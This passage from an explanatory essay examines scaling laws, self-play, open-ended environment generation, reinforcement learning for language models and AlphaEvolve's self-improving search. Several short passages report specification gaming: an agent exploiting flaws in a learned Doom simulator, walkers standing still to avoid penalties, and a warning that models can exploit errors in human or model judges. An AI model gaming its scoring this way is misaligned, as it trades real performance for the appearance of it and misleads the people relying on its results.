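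### What has happened to networks since 2018

Guttenberg and colleagues thought neural networks had better prospects. Accuracy in image recognition had kept rising with the logarithm of the number of training images, from ten million to about three billion, as long as the networks were large enough. Networks could even memorise random labels, so the training method did not seem to exclude complicated solutions. They concluded that computing time and data limited the methods of the day, and that the algorithms had no obvious built-in saturation.

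This has held up well for prediction error. The cited language experiments covered about two orders of magnitude of data. Developers have since trained on trillions of tokens, and the error has continued to fall. But some of that progress came from the switch to transformers, which removed a limit in the older design.

Experiments have shown that the diversity barrier is real. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before, and found that the rarer kinds of text gradually disappeared. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that keeping the original human text in the training set prevents this collapse. These results suggest that networks have avoided the barrier largely because people supply the variety in their training data.

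Guttenberg and colleagues had expressed a similar reservation about complexity. In the scaling experiments they reviewed, the complexity came from outside the network, from a process presumably at least as complex as the network modelling it. Those experiments are good evidence that networks can absorb complexity, but they do not test whether networks can generate it.

### Data as a surface to be filled in

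Several theories try to explain why the loss falls as a power law, and each has implications for where the decline stops. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gave a geometric explanation. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended it from model size to data.

A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but such photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as angle, lighting and the person's age. The possible photographs therefore form something like a smooth surface, called a manifold, within the space of all images. Its dimension, d, is the number of independent ways the photographs vary. With more data or parameters, a network can divide the manifold into smaller regions and make a separate prediction in each.

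Halving the spacing between points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat map, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. If the network approximates a smooth curve with short straight lines, its error shrinks with the square of the spacing. The usual measures of loss shrink roughly with the square of that error, so halving the spacing divides the loss by 16. The loss therefore falls with the amount of data, D, as:

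L ∝ D^(−4/d)

Halving the loss takes four times as much data when d = 8 and about a thousand times as much when d = 40. Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.066 for word prediction, which would imply about 60 dimensions.

The relation held when Bahri and colleagues used artificial data of known dimension, but it was less clear for real images. They found that the exponent depended on the images but barely on the recognition task. Merging the categories that a network had to recognise left the exponent unchanged, whereas switching to different images or adding noise changed it strongly.

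In this theory, improvement continues as long as data and parameters both grow, until only the error due to noise remains. If the network already has plenty of one, adding more of it only brings the loss closer to a level set by the other. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports this pattern in models of molecules. As the models grew, their loss quickly approached its limit, which suggested that data had become the main bottleneck.

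### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead of geometry. They suppose that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and that a network either has each one or lacks it. It learns the most frequently used ones first. The share of predictions that use the k-th skill follows a power law:

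p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If α = 1, the most common skill matters for 61 per cent of predictions, the second for 15 per cent and the third for 7 per cent. Suppose a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill, and its loss on a prediction is 3 bits without the relevant skill and 1 bit with it.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 2 | 1.48 |
| 1 million | 24 | 1.05 |
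| 100 million | 246 | 1.005 |

Each hundredfold increase in data brings about ten times as many skills and removes about 90 per cent of the loss above 1 bit. The later skills are needed so rarely that each one barely changes the average loss. Individual skills can therefore appear suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. Each puzzle was to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. As the networks grew or received more data, they abruptly began to solve individual puzzles, roughly from most to least common, and the average loss followed a power law.

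The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 words and word pieces that a small model predicted well, and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same parts of the network. Many groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of −1.24. The theory required −1.08, and the difference is within the margin of error, which is at least 0.2. But most predictions improved gradually across several model sizes, so under the theory each would have to depend on many skills. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process may be a simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory also usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps.

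If the list of skills is endless, a growing network never finishes learning, although its loss approaches a floor (1 bit in the example). A skill that never helps with any training example has a frequency of zero, so in this theory no amount of scale would teach it, and the loss would not show that it was missing.

### Power laws without a power law in the data

The theory of skills explains one power law by assuming another in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether the data need to follow a power law. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, then generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to a random neighbour. Each point had close to the average number of links, and nothing in the sequences followed a power law. Small transformers learned to predict the next point.

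The loss still fell as a power law, with exponents of about −1.03 for model size and −0.75 for data. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted exponential curves, which approach their floor much sooner, but the power law's squared error was about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data. When they switched from random sequences of word pairs to text generated by small transformers, the exponent for model size went from about −0.98 to −0.5, close to its value for real text.

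The lowest possible loss in this experiment is easy to calculate. From a point with 13 neighbours, even a perfect predictor has only a one-in-13 chance of naming the next point, which leaves a loss of 3.7 bits. The task is finite, because a model that knows every link has nothing more to learn, yet the loss approaches its minimum along the same kind of curve as a language model's. A smooth power law is useful for predicting the next stretch of training, but it is poor evidence that much remains to be learned after that.

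Liu and Gore also think power laws can arise even when the data contains none. They attribute these power laws to the way transformers turn scores into probabilities, pack many features into a limited number of dimensions, and average out errors across layers. Together, these effects would make the part of the loss above the floor shrink in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so each halving would take 64 times as much compute.

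None of these theories yet establishes where the floor is for language. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted results from the Pythia language models that Michaud and colleagues had used, including a floor nearly doubled the exponent for model size. The estimates also changed with the range of results they fitted. They add that small models often fail because training does not find a good solution, even though the model could represent one. Ideal training at each size might therefore change the curve or remove the power law.

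### Bacteria in a constant environment

Biology offers a rare test of whether gains stop when conditions stay the same. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida study, started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one strain. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each population into fresh liquid with the same small amount of sugar. The transferred bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The researchers also freeze samples so they can later grow evolved bacteria alongside the ancestor and measure fitness as the ratio of their growth rates.

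Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves over 50,000 generations in 2013. One has a ceiling, at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness, and the other is a power law without one:

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Here w is fitness and t is the number of generations.

| Generations | Fitness on the curve with a ceiling | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
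| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law fitted better than the curve with a ceiling. Using only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted later fitness accurately, whereas the curve with a ceiling predicted too little improvement. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested both curves on new data from more than 1,100 competitions. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1 per cent. The power law had predicted 3.9 per cent and the curve with a ceiling 1.3 per cent.

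Fitness first rose in visible steps, as *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes, because early mutations had large effects. Gains later slowed because a beneficial mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fit, and because lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, so some of those mutations are lost. Under the power law, fitness rises by 0.46 in the first 10,000 generations but by only 0.03 in the 10,000 after generation 50,000. Eventually, each doubling of fitness takes about 1,500 times as many generations as the previous one.

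A ceiling may still exist beyond the range of the data. The two curves differ widely at a million generations, but reaching that point would take about 400 years. Shorter experiments on yeast cannot settle whether a ceiling exists. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* found that the power law was the most probable model for several sets of yeast populations, but its tests did not reject any of the alternatives, and a model with saturation did nearly as well on one set.

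The bacteria are a useful comparison for self-directed growth because the researchers kept the outside inputs constant, and the populations still improved for decades on the same daily food. Several evolved much higher mutation rates and then gained fitness faster, which is a modest case of evolution changing its own search process. But improvement clearly slowed over the full 50,000 generations, so this was not self-sustaining acceleration.

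Fitness is also a narrow measure. One population evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical in the liquid that none of the others could use. Lenski and colleagues had to leave that population out of the new comparison because the standard test no longer worked on it. The curve therefore shows steady progress at one task but omits the experiment's most striking new ability.

### Whether human text sets a ceiling

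If a network's complexity comes from outside data, training on human writing might limit a language model to human ability. The model lowers its loss by matching the probability that people would write each word given the words before it. If writers get a certain sum wrong a tenth of the time, a perfect predictor will give the wrong answers a total probability of a tenth. A model that sampled its answers from those probabilities would be wrong as often as the writers.

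The main reply is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right must factor the product to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky did not expect language models to manage this for large primes. The example shows that the training goal extends beyond human ability, but not that training will produce such ability. If Michaud and colleagues are right, such skills would come very late, because they improve few predictions.

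Models can also do better than the examples they learn from by averaging out mistakes. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in a chess position, and the rest divide evenly among six worse ones. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, while one that always chooses the most popular move plays it every time.

Experiments have shown that networks can perform better than the examples they learn from. In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About 11 per cent of the labels were right, including those right by chance, but the networks identified more than 90 per cent of new digits correctly. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. When they made it favour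 its most probable moves, it played at a rating of about 1500.

These results show that a model can exceed the level of the individual examples it was trained on. But averaging removes only mistakes that differ from person to person. If half the players make the same mistake, a model that plays the most popular move will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues found no such improvement when they trained on players rated up to 1500, which they linked to less variety in those players' moves.

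A program that learns from examples needs information from outside those examples to correct a mistake that everyone makes. Guttenberg and colleagues pointed to Go, where a program can search ahead from a position, find a better move than the one its network first chose, and train the network to choose that move. After months of training this way, programs beat the best human players. The rules of Go determine which moves win, so a program can discover strategies that no person has shown it. However, Guttenberg and colleagues expected any fixed game to limit how much useful complexity players can find in it.

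## Learning in simulated worlds and by self-play

Programs that teach themselves Go rely on both scaling and simulation. Each is a neural network that improves with size and compute, and all its training data comes from simulated games. People supply the rules and the computers but no examples of good play. Researchers have since applied the same approach to obstacle courses, video-game worlds and automatically marked mathematics problems, and the results give some evidence of how far a network can get by learning from experience it generates itself.

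### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the standard example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. For any board position, the network gives a probability to each legal move and estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Training starts from random connection strengths and repeats a loop:

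1. The program looks ahead by simulating many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often.
2. It counts how often it tried each move and uses the counts to choose one. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the result.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to the counts from the search.
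5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

For each position, training reduces this quantity, along with a small penalty on large connection strengths:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and p is the probability the network gave that move. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and estimates the result at 0.2. The search gives them shares of 20, 70 and 10 per cent, and the player goes on to win, which counts as 1. The estimate was 0.8 too low, and the network's probability for the second move was less than half the search's share. Training shifts the network's outputs slightly towards the actual result and the search's shares. A single win may be due to luck, but luck averages out over many thousands of games.

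Self-play also provides opponents of the right strength. The result of a game carries the most information, one bit, when both players are equally likely to win. A beginner who loses to a grandmaster 99 times in 100 gets only about 0.08 bits per game. In self-play the opponent is always as good as the player, so the games get harder as the player improves.

Besides an equal opponent, the network needs the search to find better moves for it to learn from. Without them, two beginners could go on making the same mistakes.

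AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. But 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games during those hours, work that would have taken a single chip more than two years. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. Critics objected that the fixed time of one minute per move handicapped Stockfish. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

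AlphaZero's self-play is autonomous search with a narrow kind of self-modification. A better network improves the search, which then produces better examples for training the next network. However, the search procedure and the learning rule stay as people wrote them. Silver and colleagues also had to train a separate network for each game, so AlphaZero's skill at chess didn't help it with shogi.

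### Scaling laws in board games

Researchers usually measure playing strength with the Elo system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-type models to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An existing program plays perfectly at these sizes, so Jones could measure how far each model was from perfect play.

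Ratings followed an S-shaped curve, starting at random play, climbing steadily and levelling off at perfect play. During the climb, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's compute would therefore win about 70 per cent of the time, which Jones rounds to two thirds. He notes that the figure is exactly two thirds in a trivial game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Skill at Hex might similarly come from having more strategies to choose from, but he treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

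Jones also found that training a model with ten times more compute reduced the compute it needed to look ahead during a game by a factor of about 15, for the same playing strength. For example, a model that needed to examine 64 positions per move would need to examine only about four after ten times the training. Jones had expected that increasing strength through search would take much less compute than doing so through training, because search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

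Neumann and Gros found similar laws in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players rotate part of the board after each move. In Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, a player's strength, γ, determines its expected score against an opponent:

expected score = γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂)

Strength grew as the 0.88 power of network size when compute was plentiful, and as the 0.55 power of compute when the network was the best size for the budget. A network twice as large is therefore expected to score 65 per cent against the original, and doubling compute gives an expected score of 59 per cent. The exponents were almost identical in the two games, but Jones's results imply a compute exponent of about 1.3 for Hex. The reason for the difference is unclear, though Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, and the game may also matter.

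Within each game, every doubling improved the odds of winning by the same factor until the Connect Four players came within about 10 points of a perfect player. In language modelling, by contrast, each doubling reduces loss by less than the one before. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because a slight improvement in judgement can decide many games. Neumann and Gros found that a network's error on positions marked by a perfect solver poorly predicted how its strength would scale.

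Perfect play limits how much a system can improve at a game. A larger game raises that limit, but reaching it takes far more compute. In Hex, adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Training on the 9 × 9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, an 11 × 11 board would take about six days, and a 19 × 19 board nearly 100,000 years.

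Self-play can also go wrong before it reaches perfect play. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that larger networks played Checkers and the African game Oware better up to a certain size, then got worse. Better settings produced stronger Oware players, so the decline began well short of perfect play.

They traced it to the positions the players meet most often. In Connect Four, the most frequent positions are openings, because every game starts from the same board and then diverges. Oware and Checkers players keep removing pieces, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. The larger networks predicted these endings better but the openings worse, even though openings matter far more and a simple search can handle most endings. During training, the largest Oware network first improved on opening positions and later lost some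 of that skill.

Michaud and colleagues' theory of skills predicts that networks learn common skills first, but it does not predict that learning rarer skills will damage the common ones. Neumann and Gros suggest that opening positions are easier to forget because their estimated values keep changing as the players improve, whereas the values of endings stay fixed. This explanation is tentative, since leaving all late positions out of training did not solve the problem. Still, it suggests that when any system generates its own training data, the experience it produces most often may not be the most useful for learning.

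### Algorithms that invent their own problems

A board game stays the same as its players improve. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed inventing problems automatically as part of a larger programme. An AI-generating algorithm would start from simple conditions and discover network designs, learning rules and training environments by itself. Clune contrasted this with the "manual" path, in which researchers find the components of intelligence one at a time and then have to combine dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine.

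Two of Clune's reasons were Sutton's argument for learned components over hand-made ones and the fact that evolution had already produced intelligence. He thought his path was somewhat more likely to succeed first, though he was very uncertain, and he considered inventing environments the hardest and least studied part. Language models have since taken a course between his path and designing AI by hand. People designed the transformer by hand, but that one design, trained on one simple task, turned out to do much of what Clune expected to require many separate parts.

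Clune and his colleagues at Uber had already built a system that invents environments. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it on two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. A small neural network controls a two-legged walker on each course. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then does three things repeatedly:

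- It alters existing courses at random, once their walkers can cope with them. It keeps a new course only if its first walker scores between 50 and 300 points there, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it prefers courses unlike earlier ones.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It tries the walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a walker if a copy of another does better.

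A walker solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. Wang and colleagues took five hard courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch. After five attempts per course, the best score across all courses was 39.6. The new walkers had learned to move forward and then stand still at the first serious obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling but none for standing still.

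A second control used a conventional curriculum, which started on flat ground and gradually raised the difficulty towards that of one of POET's courses. It used as many training steps as POET had spent on the line of courses leading there. Walkers trained this way often solved the easier target courses but failed on the harder ones. When the researchers ran POET without moving walkers between courses, it solved no courses in the hardest category.

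One walker's history shows why these moves matter. On flat ground it had learned to shuffle in a crouch, which worked well enough that further training did not change it. A copy moved to a course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and it learned to stand up and jump. The upright walker then moved back to the flat course and eventually scored 349 points there, compared with 309 for the croucher. Training on the harder course improved its performance on the easier one, but a plan that steadily raised the difficulty would not have included the move back.

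The comparison favours POET in one respect. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, and the training budget for the curriculum excluded the unsuccessful branches of POET's search. The experiment shows that POET can solve problems that direct training cannot, but not that it would need less computation to solve a problem chosen in advance.

### Larger worlds and learned simulators

In 2021 DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning team applied similar ideas in XLand, a three-dimensional simulated world. A program generated the landscapes and made games by combining simple goals, such as holding a certain object or staying in sight of another player. It also chose training tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. Each final agent had practised on about 3.4 million tasks. The agents made some progress on almost every new task from the same generator, and on hand-designed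 games such as hide-and-seek.

The same laboratory's AdA, short for adaptive agent, followed in 2023. It made several attempts at an unfamiliar task and kept a memory of them, so it could change its approach after a failure. It improved within minutes, about as fast as people did, without any change to its connection strengths. Results got better as the researchers enlarged the network from 6 million to 265 million parameters and the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion. A wider variety of tasks thus helped much as more data does in language modelling. The tests still took place in a world with XLand's objects and physics, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would do elsewhere.

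A hand-written simulator includes only what its programmers thought to put in. A learned simulator is a neural network, trained largely on video, that predicts what an agent would see after each action. DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a person or agent can explore at 24 frames a second. At launch, its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes and allowed a limited range of actions. Later that year DeepMind put SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini language model, into Genie's worlds. Gemini also proposed tasks for the agent and judged its attempts, and the agent trained on the results.

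Dreamer 4, published by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also in 2025, gives the clearest measurement of learning inside such a simulator. They trained a simulator on recordings of people playing Minecraft, then trained an agent inside it. Although the agent had never practised in the real game, it could find diamonds there, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts.

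Agents can also learn false lessons from learned simulators. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned copy of the game *Doom*. The agent discovered a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. This trick exploited a flaw in the copy and didn't work in the real game. Adding randomness to the simulator fixed the problem by making the trick unreliable. More training inside a flawed simulator can make an agent perform worse outside it, because training reinforces whatever scores well in the simulator.

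### Reinforcement learning for language models

A mathematics problem with a known answer can serve as a simple environment for a language model. The model writes several solutions, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the reasoning that led to correct ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this procedure alone raised one model's score on a hard school competition from 16 to 71 per cent.

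In October 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, based on more than 400,000 hours of work by graphics processors (GPU-hours). They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved before this training, and A is the ceiling. C is compute, C_mid is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how quickly the share rises with compute. Suppose the model starts at 20 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent, C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It then solves 40 per cent after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56.4 per cent after 10,000 and 59.6 per cent after 100,000. Increasing compute to a million GPU-hours would add less than half a percentage point.

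Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it predicted the second half well. Despite its different shape, the curve resembles the laws for language modelling. Far past the curve's midpoint, the gap between R and A shrinks as a power law, much as a language model's loss approaches its floor. The important difference is that A was far below 100 per cent and researchers could change it.

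Some changes to the training method affected only how fast the model improved, while others changed its performance ceiling, A. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised A from 52 to 61 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters. A much larger model had a ceiling of 71 per cent, and letting a model write longer solutions also raised the ceiling. The ceiling therefore depends on the model, the method and the set of problems. A developer who stopped when one curve flattened could miss gains from a better method.

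The main cause of a ceiling is probably that this training can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 16 attempts have a 1.6 per cent chance of including a success. If every attempt fails, marking the answers doesn't show which was closest. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models much better at solving problems on the first attempt, but the original models solved more of them when allowed very many attempts. This suggests that training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

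Other results show that the boundary can move. A team at Nvidia reported that longer training on more varied tasks solved some problems that the original model never had. When progress stalled again, the team restarted it by having the model make 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16, which would raise the 1.6 per cent chance in the example to 40 per cent. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small models on artificial problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen before. Reinforcement learning added new ability only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the problems lay just beyond what the model could already do. POET chooses obstacle courses by nearly the same rule.

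Training a language model on marked problems may also take a lot of compute for the improvement it brings. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared charts that OpenAI had published for its o1 model and estimated that ten times more reinforcement learning improved the model as much as letting it think three times longer over each answer. In Hex, Jones found that the same increase in training matched 15 times more search. Ord's estimate is rough because the charts were unlabelled, but it suggests that Jones's ratio does not hold for language models.

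### Whether endless worlds remove the limit

All these systems improve only as far as their world and its scoring rule allow. AlphaZero could not improve beyond perfect play, and POET's settings limit how wide a gap and how tall a stump can be, so it can eventually run out of harder courses. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that even a simulator with a vast number of adjustable tasks offers only the kinds of experience its designers built in. Wang and colleagues likewise doubted that any amount of competition at a fixed task, such as Go, could produce a system that writes poetry or invents mathematics.

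Jiang and colleagues propose adding an outer loop that keeps looking for new training data and extending the simulator. They argue that a system could go on becoming more general if the supply of worlds never ends. Researchers have tested parts of this proposal.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) removed the limits on the obstacle courses. A small neural network now generated the terrain, so a course could have any shape at any level of detail. To recognise new kinds of course without listing their features in advance, the researchers compared how the walkers ranked on each one. If three walkers finish in the same order on two courses, the second adds nothing new by this measure, however different it looks, whereas a course that reverses their order probably requires a different skill. The number of new courses that the system both invented and solved levelled off for the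 original POET but was still rising for the new version when the runs ended.

This is good evidence that a richer generator can postpone saturation. But every course was still a strip of ground that the same two-legged body had to cross. An endless supply of problems can also be narrow. A program could generate longer and longer addition problems forever, but a student who mastered them all would have learned only addition. The computation needed may also rise quickly, as it did with larger Hex boards.

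The scoring rule is harder to extend than the simulated world. In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues built Absolute Zero, in which a language model invented programming puzzles and then solved them. A computer ran the code to check each answer, and the model was rewarded more for setting puzzles that it could solve only sometimes. It improved at mathematics and programming without any problems written by people. R-Zero, a similar system from the same year, invented mathematics problems but had no independent check, so it treated the model's most common answer as correct. As the problems became harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds, and further rounds eventually made the model worse.

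A model can therefore keep improving on problems it generates itself as long as something outside the model reliably checks its answers. Such checks exist for games, formal proofs and much of programming. Essays, business plans and scientific theories are usually judged by people or another model instead, and a model in training can learn to exploit errors in those judgements, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent exploited flaws in its simulated monsters.

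A stronger test of endlessly generated worlds would use problems from outside the generator. Researchers could train agents in generated worlds with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, then test them all on games and tasks built by other people. If scores kept rising inside the generator but levelled off outside it, the extra worlds would be adding only variety that the agents had already mastered.

According to *The Eon of Simulation*, a personal essay, the value of such training depends on how much the simulation costs to run and how well its lessons transfer to the real world. The essay attributes the rapid progress of language models to text doing well on both counts. Training in the real world would solve the transfer problem, but real experiments are slow, expensive and often impossible to undo. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, whereas a drug trial takes years no matter how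 capable the system that designed the drug.

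## Evolutionary search driven by language models

A computer can often check a program by running it and measuring the result, so language models can search for better programs by a process much like digital evolution. Tierra and Avida relied on random copying errors for variation, but in these newer systems a trained model writes the changes. One such system has reduced the training time of the language models that power it, and another edits its own code.

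### How the search works

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) divides it into a generator, which is a language model, and an evaluator, which scores programs and usually comes from the user. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that connects them:

1. A person writes a simple starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies the code that scores it.
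2. The computer picks a parent program from an archive, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
3. The language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The computer applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the archive, and the loop returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's archive keeps other programs besides the current best. It borrows from an older method that keeps the best program of each kind, and from another that splits the population into groups that evolve mostly separately. A fast program that uses a lot of memory and a slow one that uses little can both stay, and a later edit may combine their ideas. This preserves variety, whose loss Guttenberg and colleagues identified as a barrier to continued novelty.

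According to *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024), a review of work combining artificial life and language models, random mutation made earlier artificial evolution slow. Suppose an improvement requires one exact edit of 20 tokens. A process that picks each token at random from 1,000 possibilities would write that edit about once in 10^60 attempts. A language model that gives each correct token a probability of 80 per cent would write it about once in 87.

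A trained model can also make several changes that work only together. In one AlphaEvolve run, the model switched a program to a training method with an extra setting and, in another part of the code, added a range of values for that setting. Without the second change, the program would have failed. An earlier system, Evolution through Large Models, used a language model to evolve programs that define simulated robots. That model was trained on code changes that programmers had saved in online repositories, each with a written explanation.

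This knowledge may also narrow the search, because a model trained on human code tends to propose the changes a programmer would. In Avida, the mutation just before the first EQU program was harmful, and few programmers would have suggested it.

Better models make the search much more efficient. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved single functions of up to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from its language model, and gained nothing from a larger one. AlphaEvolve evolves files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, so it can use about 100 hours of computing to score a single candidate. Novikov and colleagues also found that it performed worse when they used only a small model, and when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of programs from the archive. The results therefore depend on both the model's knowledge and the accumulation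 of earlier improvements.

### AlphaEvolve's mathematical results

The most famous result concerns matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computation in a neural network. Multiplying two 2 × 2 grids of numbers in the usual way takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7 multiplications but more additions. A 4 × 4 grid is a 2 × 2 grid of smaller 2 × 2 grids, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the real numbers.

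AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method can be applied repeatedly to larger grids, unlike other methods that use fewer than 49. A 4,096 × 4,096 grid allows six rounds, because 4^6 = 4,096. This takes about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than six rounds of a 49-multiplication method, since (48/49)^6 ≈ 0.88. The practical saving would be smaller, because such methods add other work.

AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for multiplication methods by gradual numerical adjustment, and improved it through 15 successive edits. The improved program then found the 48-step method. AlphaEvolve beat the best known result for 14 of the matrix sizes that Novikov and colleagues tested.

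AlphaEvolve also searched for solutions to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and improved on it for about 20 per cent. Many improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that all touched a central one of the same size, one more than the previous record. For several problems it evolved a series of search programs, each with a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best answer so far. Early programs were good at making large improvements to poor answers, and later ones at making fine adjustments.

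These results are strong examples of autonomous search because nobody specified the new methods, but people did choose the problems. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems with improved answers and advised on how to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. If a problem is badly stated, the search can find an answer that scores well but is worthless.

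Researchers outside Google have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the approach does not depend on Google's own models.

### Savings in computing and in training Gemini

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. One task was to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if most of its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve evolved this rule for ranking the machines that could take a job:

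score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c and m are the shares of the machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would use. A machine scores −2.4 if the job would use 20 per cent of each, but −4.75 if it would use 10 per cent of the processor capacity and 40 per cent of the memory. This scoring helps avoid using up one resource while leaving the other idle. After adopting the rule everywhere, Google recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of its computing capacity.

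AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models also write AlphaEvolve's edits, so this is a measured case of an AI system speeding up the training of its successor.

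The two percentages imply that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent. For comparison, if the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, ordinary algorithmic progress saves 1 per cent of compute in about three and a half days.

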